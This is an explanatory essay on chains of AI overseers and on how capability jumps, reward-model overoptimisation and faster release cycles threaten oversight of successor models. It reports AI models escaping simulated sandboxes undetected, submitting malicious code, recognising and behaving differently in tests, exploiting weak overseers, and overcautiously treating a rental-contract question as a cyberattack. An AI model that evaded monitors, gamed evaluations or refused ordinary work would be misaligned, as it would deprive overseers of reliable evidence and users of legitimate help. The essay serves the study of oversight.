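| 2 | 250 | 50 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 167 | −33 | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | 125 | −75 | 61% | 14% |

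Splitting the gap into two steps works slightly better than crossing it in one, but adding more steps lowers the chance that the whole chain succeeds. Each step is more likely to succeed as the steps get smaller, but its success rate never exceeds 76%, the overseer's chance against an opponent of equal ability. A chain of ten steps would succeed only 3% of the time.

If the domain gap is also 500, the game favours neither side. One step then succeeds 5% of the time and two steps 4%. Smaller steps make each contest closer to even, but a chain of nearly even contests usually fails within a few steps. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best in this case, however large the gap.

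Splitting helps much more when the overseer has a large built-in advantage. If that advantage is 600 points and the general gap is still 500, oversight succeeds 64% of the time with one step, 78% with two, 79% with three and 78% with four. As the advantage grows, the best step size approaches about 174 general points, so the smallest possible steps aren't best even when the advantage is very large.

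Overseers can also gain an advantage as their general ability rises from step to step. Suppose the game favours neither side at the first overseer's level, but each point of general ability adds two points of skill as an overseer and only one as an opponent. For a gap of 500 points in general ability, one step still succeeds 5% of the time, but two or three steps succeed about 10% of the time, because later overseers have an advantage that the first lacks. In debate, Mafia and Wargames, the best number of steps rises with the gap for this reason. In Backdoor Code, opponents gain more from general ability than overseers do. In the model, two steps are best for some gaps in that game, but one step is best again for larger gaps.

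None of these figures is close to what people accept from other dangerous technologies. Engels and colleagues mention the American standard for nuclear reactors, which requires less than one case of core damage in 10,000 years of operation. For a 12-stage chain to fail less than once in 10,000 attempts, each stage would have to fail less than about once in 120,000.

They also consider a developer who must repeat such a process at regular intervals, where any failure means permanent loss of control. With a 10% risk each time, the chance of still being in control falls to half after about 6.6 rounds. If there is a round every six months, that takes a little over three years. If there is one every month and a half, it takes about ten months. In this calculation, a faster pace shortens the time between rounds but doesn't change the risk of each one.

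### Too gloomy or too hopeful?

The calculation multiplies the success rates as if the stages were independent, but stages that share a weakness will tend to fail together. Two stages that each succeed 60% of the time will both succeed 36% of the time if they are independent, but 60% of the time if they always succeed or fail together. Multiplying can therefore underestimate the overall success rate. It can also overestimate it, because a model may pass the first stage with flaws that nobody found and then do worse as the next overseer than the game results suggest. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between stages could either compound errors or reduce them.

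Another simplification is that each stage consists of one game. Consider the overseer in the table that wins 43% of the time. If it plays five independent games and needs to catch the opponent only once, it succeeds 94% of the time. If it has to catch the opponent every time, it succeeds about 1% of the time. Testing a model before anyone relies on it could resemble the first case, provided that developers know what to do after they catch it. Giving a model access to important systems for months is more like the second. The single-game estimate of the overseer's success could therefore be far too low or far too high, depending on how developers use the model.

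The opponents were also instructed to misbehave. A real system might not be hostile, so the estimates are too pessimistic as forecasts of losing control. Suppose each new model has a one in five chance of being hostile, independently of the others, and a stage can fail only when its new model is hostile. In the case with a domain gap of 300, one step then succeeds 83% of the time, two steps 78% and three 75%. The risk of failure is much lower than when every model is hostile, but splitting the gap no longer helps, because each extra model is another chance to create a hostile one.

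A model that has only been prompted to act adversarially has had no practice at it, and training could produce a more skilful opponent. Engels and colleagues wanted to train models to behave adversarially but couldn't do this with many of the commercial ones. Their results may therefore overstate how well overseers would do against a system that really was trying to avoid detection.

Chatbot Arena is a doubtful measure of intelligence because it records which replies people like, and friendly or well-formatted answers can win votes without being more intelligent. People may also rate two models as equal when both are too good for them to judge. A gap of 400 points between very advanced models could then greatly understate their difference in ability, which would make the estimates too optimistic at the levels that matter most for a long chain.

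The tested models had general ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of 274 points. A gap of 400 is therefore outside anything the researchers observed, and a gap of 1,000 is far outside it. They ran most of the games between February and April 2025, with models much weaker than today's. Their estimates extend the fitted lines and assume that neither side reaches a plateau. The estimates would be too optimistic if overseers plateaued first, and too pessimistic if opponents did, as happened in the counting game.

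The most optimistic assumption is that a defeated opponent becomes a trustworthy overseer. Nobody retrained the loser in any of these games, and identifying the enemy in Mafia doesn't make that player honest. A real stage has to detect bad behaviour, correct it and produce a system that will faithfully oversee the next one, but the win rates measure only detection. If detection succeeded 90% of the time and correction worked in 80% of those cases, a stage would succeed 72% of the time, and four such stages would all succeed only 27% of the time.

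## What happens if capability jumps between stages?

In the chess experiments and the oversight games, researchers split up a gap they had already measured. A developer learns how large a step was only after training the frontier model, and it may be much larger than anyone planned for. The inductive argument for trusting a chain applies only to gaps up to some size *g*. A larger step might cause an obvious failure, which people could try to fix, or one that looks like success.

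### From bad rankings to a trusted overseer

Suppose an older model rates a new model's changes to a large program, and the new model turns out to be far better at programming than its overseer.

1. The new model writes changes that the old one can't follow. The old model can still reject code that crashes, but it chooses between the rest by signs such as tidy comments and a confident explanation.
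2. Training turns those choices into rewards, so the new model produces more of the signs.
3. With enough training, the new model finds mistakes that the old one makes regularly, such as never checking a certain kind of file. Its ratings keep rising while the quality of its code stalls or falls.
4. The developer approves the new model as the next overseer because it has the best ratings so far.

A simple calculation shows how much the first step matters. Suppose the new model writes 100 versions of each change and training favours the one with the highest rating. If ratings and quality both follow bell curves, the top-rated version's rating is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above average. If the correlation between ratings and quality is 0.9, its quality is about 2.3 standard deviations above average. If the jump cuts that correlation to 0.2, its quality is only about 0.5 standard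 deviations above average, and most of its high rating comes from other things that impress the overseer.

A poor overseer in this calculation wastes effort but never makes the work worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that optimising against a poor overseer can make the work worse. A large reward model stood in for the human and supplied the labels for training much smaller reward models. The researchers then optimised language models against the small ones. The small reward models' scores kept rising, but the large one's rose at first and then fell.

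When the researchers simply picked the best of many answers, the large model's score followed a curve:

gain = *d* × (α − β × *d*)

Here *d* measures how far the outputs have moved from those of the original model, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β is the rate at which exploiting the small reward model reduces that improvement. The gain peaks at *d* = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. Larger reward models allowed more improvement before the decline, so a better overseer postpones it.

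Making the *trained* model larger, however, did not make the peak come earlier. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked after moving about the same distance. This is some evidence that a wider gap doesn't automatically make exploitation worse, but it is weak evidence about a large jump, because a model five times the size may not discover any new kind of trick.

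Irving's Go program fails in the same way. It learns to beat one weak opponent, then loses to a strong one. He told 80,000 Hours that this happens to people too. When he was about a 1-dan amateur and played too many weak opponents, he had to resist moves that worked only against them. Self-play avoids the problem because the opponent improves along with the program, but when capability jumps between stages in a chain, the overseer doesn't improve with it.

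In the fourth step, the failure of one training run carries over to later stages because the new model rates its successor. Even if that successor is only slightly more capable, its overseer has learned to produce convincing work rather than correct work. Keeping every later capability increase small won't fix this. The ratings wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem either, because a jump would look like an unusually good stage.

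### Why the jump might be decisive

Leo Gao's *takes on takeoff* describes three ways a jump could happen. Somebody might discover an unexpected technique. A known technique that never worked on small models might start working on large ones, producing a different kind of thinking. Or the model might think much as before but cross a threshold at which more of the same thinking has very different effects.

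The second possibility is hard for safety researchers to prepare for because many techniques don't work yet, and nobody knows which of them would start working with more computing power. Several labs might find such a technique at about the same time, so the jump could seem predictable in hindsight and still have alignment properties that nobody had studied. The third possibility leaves researchers with more usable knowledge. If the model's internal structure hasn't changed much, some facts about it might still be true after the jump, although many alignment methods would stop working.

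Go is the usual example of AI passing quickly through human level. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) points out that in about a year AI went from never having won a match against the worst professionals to never losing one against the best. If the range between an ordinary expert and the best human is this narrow, a chain with large steps might skip it, going from a model too weak to replace human overseers to one already beyond them.

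Speed alone doesn't make a jump dangerous. Go programs improved quickly, and nobody lost control of one. But in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky expected fast gains to break many of the conditions that alignment methods depend on, all at once. Some problems also can't appear early. A weak system has no workable plan for getting rid of its operators, so developers can't observe how it would behave if it had one. The first real test comes with the first system that does, and the developers may not survive a failure.

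Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called the event a "sharp left turn" in a post from the same year. He claimed that at some point an AI's abilities will start to generalise far beyond its training, into fields such as physics and psychology, while its good behaviour won't. He compared this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and it produced brains that could work out how to reach the moon. But humans didn't come to care about leaving as many descendants as possible, and they invented contraception.

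Both writers had a reason to expect an AI's abilities to generalize further than its values. An AI with a false belief about chemistry will get bad results whatever it is trying to do, and it can use those results to correct the belief. If its goals are slightly wrong, only its overseer can provide that kind of correction, and the overseer's abilities don't jump along with the AI's.

Irving is more hopeful than they are but also expects a phase shift between human level and superintelligence, because today's training data and environments are mostly at or below human level and nobody has observed what happens above it. A model that now cheats on small tasks might, without any change in its goals, realise that some large and terrible plan has become feasible, and he sees no strong argument that it would then become good.

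### Would good behaviour survive the jump?

In August 2026 Yudkowsky and Irving debated these questions for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. They began by taking turns stating beliefs and raising a hand to show how strongly they disagreed. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky first said that he expected "superalignment", the alignment of systems far more capable than people, to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving strongly disagreed.

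In his interview with 80,000 Hours that month, Irving said that none of the scalable oversight methods in use definitely works at scale, even in a mathematical model of superintelligence. He also thinks developers may have to hit a very precise target, in which case they will fail. He hopes the target is wide enough that a system close to good behaviour will produce training signals that bring it closer still. He calls this a basin of attraction, and thinks there may be bad basins as well.

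Suppose an error rate below 10% halves at every stage, because a mostly good overseer corrects more errors than it introduces, while a rate above 10% grows by half. If a capability jump adds 8 percentage points to a chain with a 1% error rate, the rate goes to 9%, then 4.5%, then about 2%. If the jump adds 12 points, the rate goes to 13%, then about 20%, then 29%. The two jumps have opposite results, but they might be hard to tell apart at the stage where they happen. Nobody knows whether real training has a boundary like this or where it would be. If Yudkowsky is right, the region where errors shrink is so small that developers would almost certainly miss it.

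Christiano's argument that AI progress will be continuous is one reply to these concerns, since gradual progress would give early warnings. But early warnings help only with problems that have mild versions, and *AGI Ruin* denies that the most serious problems do.

Quintin Pope criticized the comparison with evolution in *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* (2023). For most of prehistory, nearly everything a person learned was lost when they died. Once people could pass on what they knew, knowledge accumulated far faster than genes could change, and human abilities grew rapidly. Pope argued that AI training has no similar loss of learning to fix, because every training step updates the model directly. He accepted that AI could still speed up its own progress by contributing to AI research. His objection therefore weakens the evidence for one kind of jump but doesn't rule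 out rapid progress. Pope has since told Liron Shapira in an interview that he thinks alignment "has been basically solved".

Another reply is that good behaviour will generalise along with everything else the model learns. According to Irving, Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, argued in about 2018, when they both worked at OpenAI, that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour and then scaled up would behave well in new situations too.

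Irving's counterexample is Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from about 2022. It answered factual questions without saying anything racist, but after the team taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote horribly racist poems. Tom Reed, the interviewer, objected that a much more capable model would surely carry the rule against racism over from facts to poems. Irving answered that Claude Fable had recently treated a question about his rental contract as a possible cyberattack. That shows that generalisation is still patchy, though excessive caution is a much milder failure than Sparrow's.

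Models learn clusters of related traits from human writing, and training can shift a whole cluster at once, for better or worse. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code, its answers also began to praise dictators. OpenAI found that the effects of training on good behaviour spread to other areas too. If such clusters stay intact as models improve, an overseer wouldn't have to check every behaviour separately. Irving is interested in this but points out that the clusters come from human-level behaviour and must somehow change in a superhuman model, and nobody has a theory of how they would change.

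There is surprisingly wide agreement that current models behave well. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), considered most current models pretty well aligned. He thought it would be a close call whether to trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus or those of a median human, but he was still very worried about future models. The dispute is over how much the alignment of current models should affect worry about future ones.

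### Overseers from the middle of a training run

Capability that jumps between two finished models may still have risen gradually during training. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of a model at various points in its training, and Irving mentions models from earlier in reinforcement learning as possible overseers for later ones. These earlier models would provide intermediate systems between the two finished ones.

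Timing is a problem, though. Suppose a new model is trained with 128 times the effective compute of the last one, at a constant rate over 100 days, and that capability depends only on effective compute. The new model matches the old one within the first day. The table shows when it reaches each further doubling of effective compute.

| Effective compute relative to the old model | Day of the run |
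|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 6.3 |
| 16 | 12.5 |
| 32 | 25 |
| 64 | 50 |
| 128 | 100 |

Three of the seven doublings happen in the first week. Developers would benefit from the early doublings only if they stopped the run repeatedly or saved the checkpoints and examined them later.

A checkpoint from day 50 also has the same training data as the later model it oversees, so it may share that model's blind spots or have learned the same tricks. And if an ability appears abruptly during training, which is one of Gao's scenarios, the last checkpoint before it appears will lack it, however closely the checkpoints are spaced. Irving would like researchers to map this on small models, using perhaps 1,000 checkpoints to find where training branches towards good or bad behaviour.

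### How large have recent steps been?

The 2026 rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made of unfamiliar interactive environments, looks like a jump, but it took several generations of models, so no single overseer would have faced the whole difference. When the test appeared in March, people could solve all the environments and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up.

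The same model scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, so nearly 30 points came from the software around the model. An overseer might approve a model in one set-up and then have to supervise a much more capable system because somebody has improved the tools. The capability gap can therefore jump between stages without any new training.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a sharper contrast between neighbouring models on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, which simulates a company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in, while both Astra models did in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports 11 successes in 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra, after an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth,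 and 12 in 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The fastest run reported in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a set-up error gave the attacker a head start, so the result doesn't show that the models could break into a well-defended company.

As an overseer, GPT-5.6 Sol could presumably confirm that a break-in had happened, because the evidence is easy to check. But it failed to find routes into the network that its successor found every time. If the successor had built that network and left such a route open, Sol would probably have approved it.

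### Thresholds and averages

A task with a threshold can make smooth progress look sudden. Suppose an attack works only if 50 steps in a row all succeed, and each new model makes half as many errors per step as the last.

| Error rate per step | Chance of completing all 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 2.5% | 28% |
| 1.25% | 53% |
| 0.625% | 73% |

The first three models improve as steadily as the last three, but an overseer who tracks only completed attacks would see almost no successes and then a rapid rise. Tracking the individual steps would give plenty of warning.

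This probably doesn't explain away the whole result on Zero Energy. Suppose Sol made 12 attempts. No successes in 12 would be unsurprising if its true success rate were about 22% or lower, and 11 in 11 would be unsurprising for a model that succeeds at least 76% of the time. In the 50-step example, going from 22% to 76% requires the error rate per step to fall from 3% to about 0.55%, more than fivefold. The ratio is roughly the same for any number of steps. But real agents can notice errors and try again, so a smaller improvement might have been enough.

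Broad indices have the opposite fault and can hide a jump. If an index averages 50 tasks and each new model suddenly masters five more, the score rises by a steady 10 points per model even though progress on each task is abrupt. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had been rising steadily, apart from an above-trend score for Gemini 4 Argon. That trend is reassuring about general ability but can't rule out a large gap in the one skill an overseer has to judge.

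Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index, on which GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie. But when Epoch's staff gave both models tasks from their own work and graded the results by hand in November 2026, Fable scored 17 points higher. A developer who chose an overseer by its index score could therefore end up with a capability gap much larger or smaller than intended.

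Changes in how much a model can do unseen may matter more for oversight than any of these scores. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing down any working. In *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026) reported that earlier models had solved problems that would take a strong student about 6 minutes, while GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes. An overseer who reads a model's written reasoning can't see any of that work.

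AISI also let models try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the cases that needed the most complicated actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

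### When the model suspects a test

An overseer uses tests to certify its successor, and those tests are informative only if the successor behaves the same way outside them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one pre-release alignment evaluation, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such an evaluation. Anthropic found that the model voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and said this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

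AISI ran into this problem when it replayed an incident from July 2026 in which Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test. In the replays, newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested. The improvement could come from better values, better recognition of tests, or both.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is untrustworthy, and that an untrustworthy model misbehaves in 30% of tests when it doesn't suspect it is being tested. If the model passes 20 independent tests, the chance that it is untrustworthy falls to about 1 in 5,000. But if an untrustworthy model suspects a test 96% of the time, and always behaves well when it does, it will misbehave in only 1.2% of tests. It then has a 79% chance of passing all 20, and a pass lowers the developer's estimate only from 20% to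 16%.

A test can be informative even when the model suspects it is being tested. The model may remark that a situation looks artificial and still do what it would have done otherwise. Even if suspicion makes it behave better, its users would be protected as long as it is just as suspicious in real use. The danger is a model that can tell tests from real use. A jump in capability could produce one, because the overseer would have designed the tests to fool a weaker model.

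## What happens if stages arrive faster than people can review them?

A chain of overseers can fail even if every capability gap is small enough for the overseer to handle, because the next model may arrive before people have finished checking the last one.

### Thirty days of review in a shorter cycle

Suppose a stage has 180 days of research followed by 30 days of review, so review fills 14% of the 210-day cycle. If AI agents do the same research ten times faster, research takes 18 days and the 30-day review fills about 62% of the cycle. The new model is no more capable than it would have been, so the capability gap hasn't changed.

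| Research speed | Research (days) | Review (days) | Whole cycle (days) | Review's share | Days of review at a constant 14% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 180 | 30 | 210 | 14% | 30 |
| 2 times | 90 | 30 | 120 | 25% | 15 |
| 4 times | 45 | 30 | 75 | 40% | 7.5 |
| 10 times | 18 | 30 | 48 | 62% | 3 |

Making research ten times faster makes the whole cycle only 4.4 times faster. As long as review takes 30 days, the cycle can't become more than seven times faster, however fast the research gets. A developer who wants the full tenfold gain has to finish the review in three days, which means reviewing less or handing most of the review to AI.

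Faster research also makes skipping review more tempting. Skipping it shortens the cycle by 14% at the original pace and by 62% at ten times that pace. At the faster pace, a developer who keeps the 30-day review completes seven stages in a year, while a rival who reviews for three days completes 17.

The developer could start work on the next model while people are still reviewing the last one, but then an unreviewed model would be helping to build its successor. During a 30-day review, the developer would complete a sixth of a stage's research at the original pace, or one and two-thirds stages at ten times that pace. If the reviewers found a serious flaw on the last day, the developer would have to discard that work or find out which parts the flaw affected.

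Thirty days of review may also stop being enough. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether its models can automate research have saturated, so they no longer separate a strong model from a stronger one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. If review doubles to 60 days while research takes 18, review takes up 77% of the cycle.

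### What people have to do at each stage

Amplification needs people to answer small questions and show how to split larger ones, debate needs them as judges, and weak-to-strong training needs them to label examples or check a sample of labels. Under any scheme, someone also has to read the evaluations and decide whether to trust the new model as the next overseer.

More staff can help with most of this. Ten reviewers working eight hours every day have 2,400 hours in a 30-day review and 240 in a three-day one. At half an hour per debate, they can judge 4,800 debates in the longer review and 480 in the shorter one. If the new model defends a dangerous answer in one debate out of 1,000, and the judges always recognise it, the chance that they would miss every such debate is under 1% with 4,800 debates and over 60% with 480. A hundred reviewers could judge 4,800 debates in three days, if the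 developer could find 90 more people who judge as well as the first ten.

The final decision is harder to divide among reviewers. An odd result in a security test may seem important only to someone who has also read a particular remark in another test's transcript. If 100 people each read a hundredth of the material, probably nobody will see both. Some evidence also takes a fixed amount of time to collect. Hiring more reviewers won't shorten a two-week trial of how a model behaves in ordinary use by staff.

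### Fewer labels that cost more

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the 2018 amplification paper, argued that reviewers are short of time rather than ability. If so, a developer has to set a budget for checking each action, and that budget determines how subtle a flaw reviewers can find.

Shlegeris expected much of the risk to come from early transformative models that aren't much smarter than people. A dangerous action by one of these could easily escape reviewers on a realistic budget, even if they would catch it by spending the whole project's budget on it. (For a model whose actions are subtle enough to defeat even the whole budget, the distinction stops mattering.)

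A developer who cuts review from 30 days to three also cuts the available reviewer hours by nine-tenths, and has to choose between many quick reviews and a few slow ones. The full 2,400 hours would allow 14,400 ten-minute reviews or 60 reviews of 40 hours each. If one software change in ten contained a security hole and quick reviewers found 5% of the holes, they would approve 1,368 of the 1,440 flawed changes they saw, and a model trained on their verdicts would learn that such holes are acceptable. Slow reviewers who found nearly all the holes would reject nearly all of the roughly six flawed changes they saw, but the model would then have only 60 examples to learn from.

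Whether 60 is enough depends on how much the model learns from each label. Shlegeris suggested that if larger models learn more from each one, the best strategy may be to produce far fewer and much more expensive labels than developers use now. He wanted careful research on this trade-off. A commenter cited one paper in which larger reinforcement-learning models needed fewer samples, although several agents were learning together in that experiment.

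He also thought researchers would still be able to label a few cases themselves, slowly and at great expense. They already work this way when they devise jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Each jailbreak takes a long time to develop, so researchers can't change a model and then quickly check a fresh batch of its actions.

This helps when staff hours are short, but not when days are short, because one person can't fit a 40-hour review into three eight-hour days. Shlegeris pointed out that if the developer lets such reviews run late, agents may sit idle while they wait for approval, and a model that learns continuously from feedback learns less well when the feedback is delayed. Labels that take many hours to produce therefore suit a developer who is willing to slow down for review.

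### How much has research sped up?

The measured effects are well short of tenfold. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers also changed what they delegated over those months, so part of the increase may have come from their getting better at choosing tasks that agents can do.

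Performance varies widely by task, which the averages don't show. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR had unusually deep access to the company's data, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, explains that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 times when it includes other developers' models. METR tentatively guessed that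 AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If research at every stage went twice as fast, a 30-day review would take up a quarter of the cycle, and would have to shrink to 15 days to keep its share constant.

In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, although AI was automating some components. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, from the same month, reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. That figure describes how involved people were in making the changes, not how well anyone checked them.

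By 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Google had released three of its small Flash models on 21 July, 13 August and 2 September (Vellum, *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained*). A release can be a minor update rather than a new stage in a chain, but these intervals of 23 and 20 days were too short for a developer to release one model and then review the next for 30 days before releasing it.

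### The queue for human reviewers

Agents already produce far more work than the people who run them could read. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. The Rundown AI reports that by October, agents were running for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. A researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day checking that work would have about ten minutes for each hour of it.

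A study of more than 700 software companies measured this effect on review. Coding agents greatly increased the amount of code developers wrote but not the amount of software the companies shipped, according to Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026). Review requests nearly doubled and review times rose by 49%, the French site Developpez.com reported in *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*. The slower reviews cancelled out the time developers had saved writing code.

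The delay could have been much worse, as a simple queue model shows. If reviewers can handle ten changes a day and changes arrive at random, a standard formula gives the average time from request to approval as 1/(10 − arrivals per day) days. The average is 0.18 days with 4.5 arrivals a day and a full day with nine, so doubling the arrivals makes it more than five times as long. With ten or more arrivals a day, the queue grows without limit.

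The firms may have avoided this because their reviewers had time to spare or because they added more reviewers. But the reviewers may also have read less carefully, and review times can't rule that out, because approving a change without reading it is also fast.

When there is too much material for people to review, developers delegate the review to AI. In July 2026, Anthropic had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. It used agents because of the volume and because it wanted to disclose quickly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts. In August, staff preparing material for METR came across the missing set, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

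Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. People could not have done this review themselves, because spending five minutes on each flagged transcript would have taken one person about 380 working years. But the result depends on a Claude model recognising misconduct by other Claude models, which may share its blind spots.

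The January incident took about seven months to surface. That is as long as one whole cycle at the original pace, or more than four cycles of 48 days, and by then the model involved could have helped to train and approve several successors. Delegation has also reached the final judgment: Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's own assessment of risk. (Whether AI can take over the deeper research on alignment is a separate question.)

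### An outside verdict after 97 days

METR's review of part of that risk report shows how long an independent check can take. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of 15 July 2026, and published the 186-page report on 14 August. METR gave its verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October, 97 days after the date the claim applied to.

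Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

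A verdict like this goes out of date quickly, because the next model may not have the same limits. In 97 days, the developer would complete less than half a cycle at the original pace, two stages with 48-day cycles, or more than four with 21-day cycles.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers therefore can't have spent most of the 97 days working hard on it, and a better arrangement could probably have produced the same verdict much sooner.

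A deeper check is harder to shorten. METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people 11 weeks and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Doing the same work in three days would take about 46 people, who would all need access to confidential data and would be interviewing the same 15 or so staff.

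That study accompanied METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. An early warning is much less useful if outsiders confirm it only 16 weeks later.

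Sometimes a delay improves the review. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the same part of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, and found the evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. It agreed because, in the months since the model's release, METR's own tests had found it incapable of research in key areas and nobody had publicly reported it automating any of them. A three-day review before release can't use such evidence, and waiting for it is safe only if the model does nothing irreversible in the meantime.

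### Will human limits slow the stages anyway?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that human and organisational change, more than AI capability, will set the pace of AI's effects. They take the automation of AI research seriously and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. If they are right about research inside the labs too, the 18-day research phase may never happen.

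The software firms' experience is good evidence for this view, since they wrote more code but shipped no more software. Google DeepMind's October finding also fits. If a quarter of the original 180 days is human work that AI can't speed up, tenfold faster agents cut research to 58.5 days instead of 18. Review then takes up 34% of the cycle, and keeping its share at 14% would leave nearly ten days for it instead of three. That is a much milder problem, but people would still have to finish the review in a third of the original time.

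The argument is weaker for oversight than for the economy. A hospital or a bank can take years to adopt a model, but the lab that built it uses it the same week to train the next one. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. The widening gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe could make the problem worse, because agents would speed up the parts of research that can be checked and leave people with the open-ended judgments, including whether to trust a new model.

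In the software firms, review slowed everything down because managers still required someone to approve each change. A lab that lets its agents merge code or start training runs without approval removes that delay. Human limits will then slow the chain only if the developer chooses to wait for people, which means deliberately slowing down despite competition.

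## Can automated alignment research keep pace?

If people are too slow to check every new model, AI systems could do both the checking and the research needed to align their successors. In 2022 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment, meaning a system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones.

Leike argued that such a system needn't be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many more ideas at once. People would only have to recognise a good idea, which he thought was often easier than having one. He also recognised the main drawback, which is that such a system might speed up the rest of AI research even more, because much of the daily work of alignment research is ordinary machine learning. One commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* rated getting good alignment research out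 of early AI systems about as important as doing the research directly, but saw "tons of ways that delegating alignment can fail".

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever that would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and scale it up with vast amounts of computing power. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, and set a goal of solving the core technical problems within four years. The team lasted about ten months. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported that both leaders had left and that OpenAI was moving the work into its other research teams. Leike went to Anthropic, which has since run the two largest tests of automated alignment research.

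### A chain that produces research

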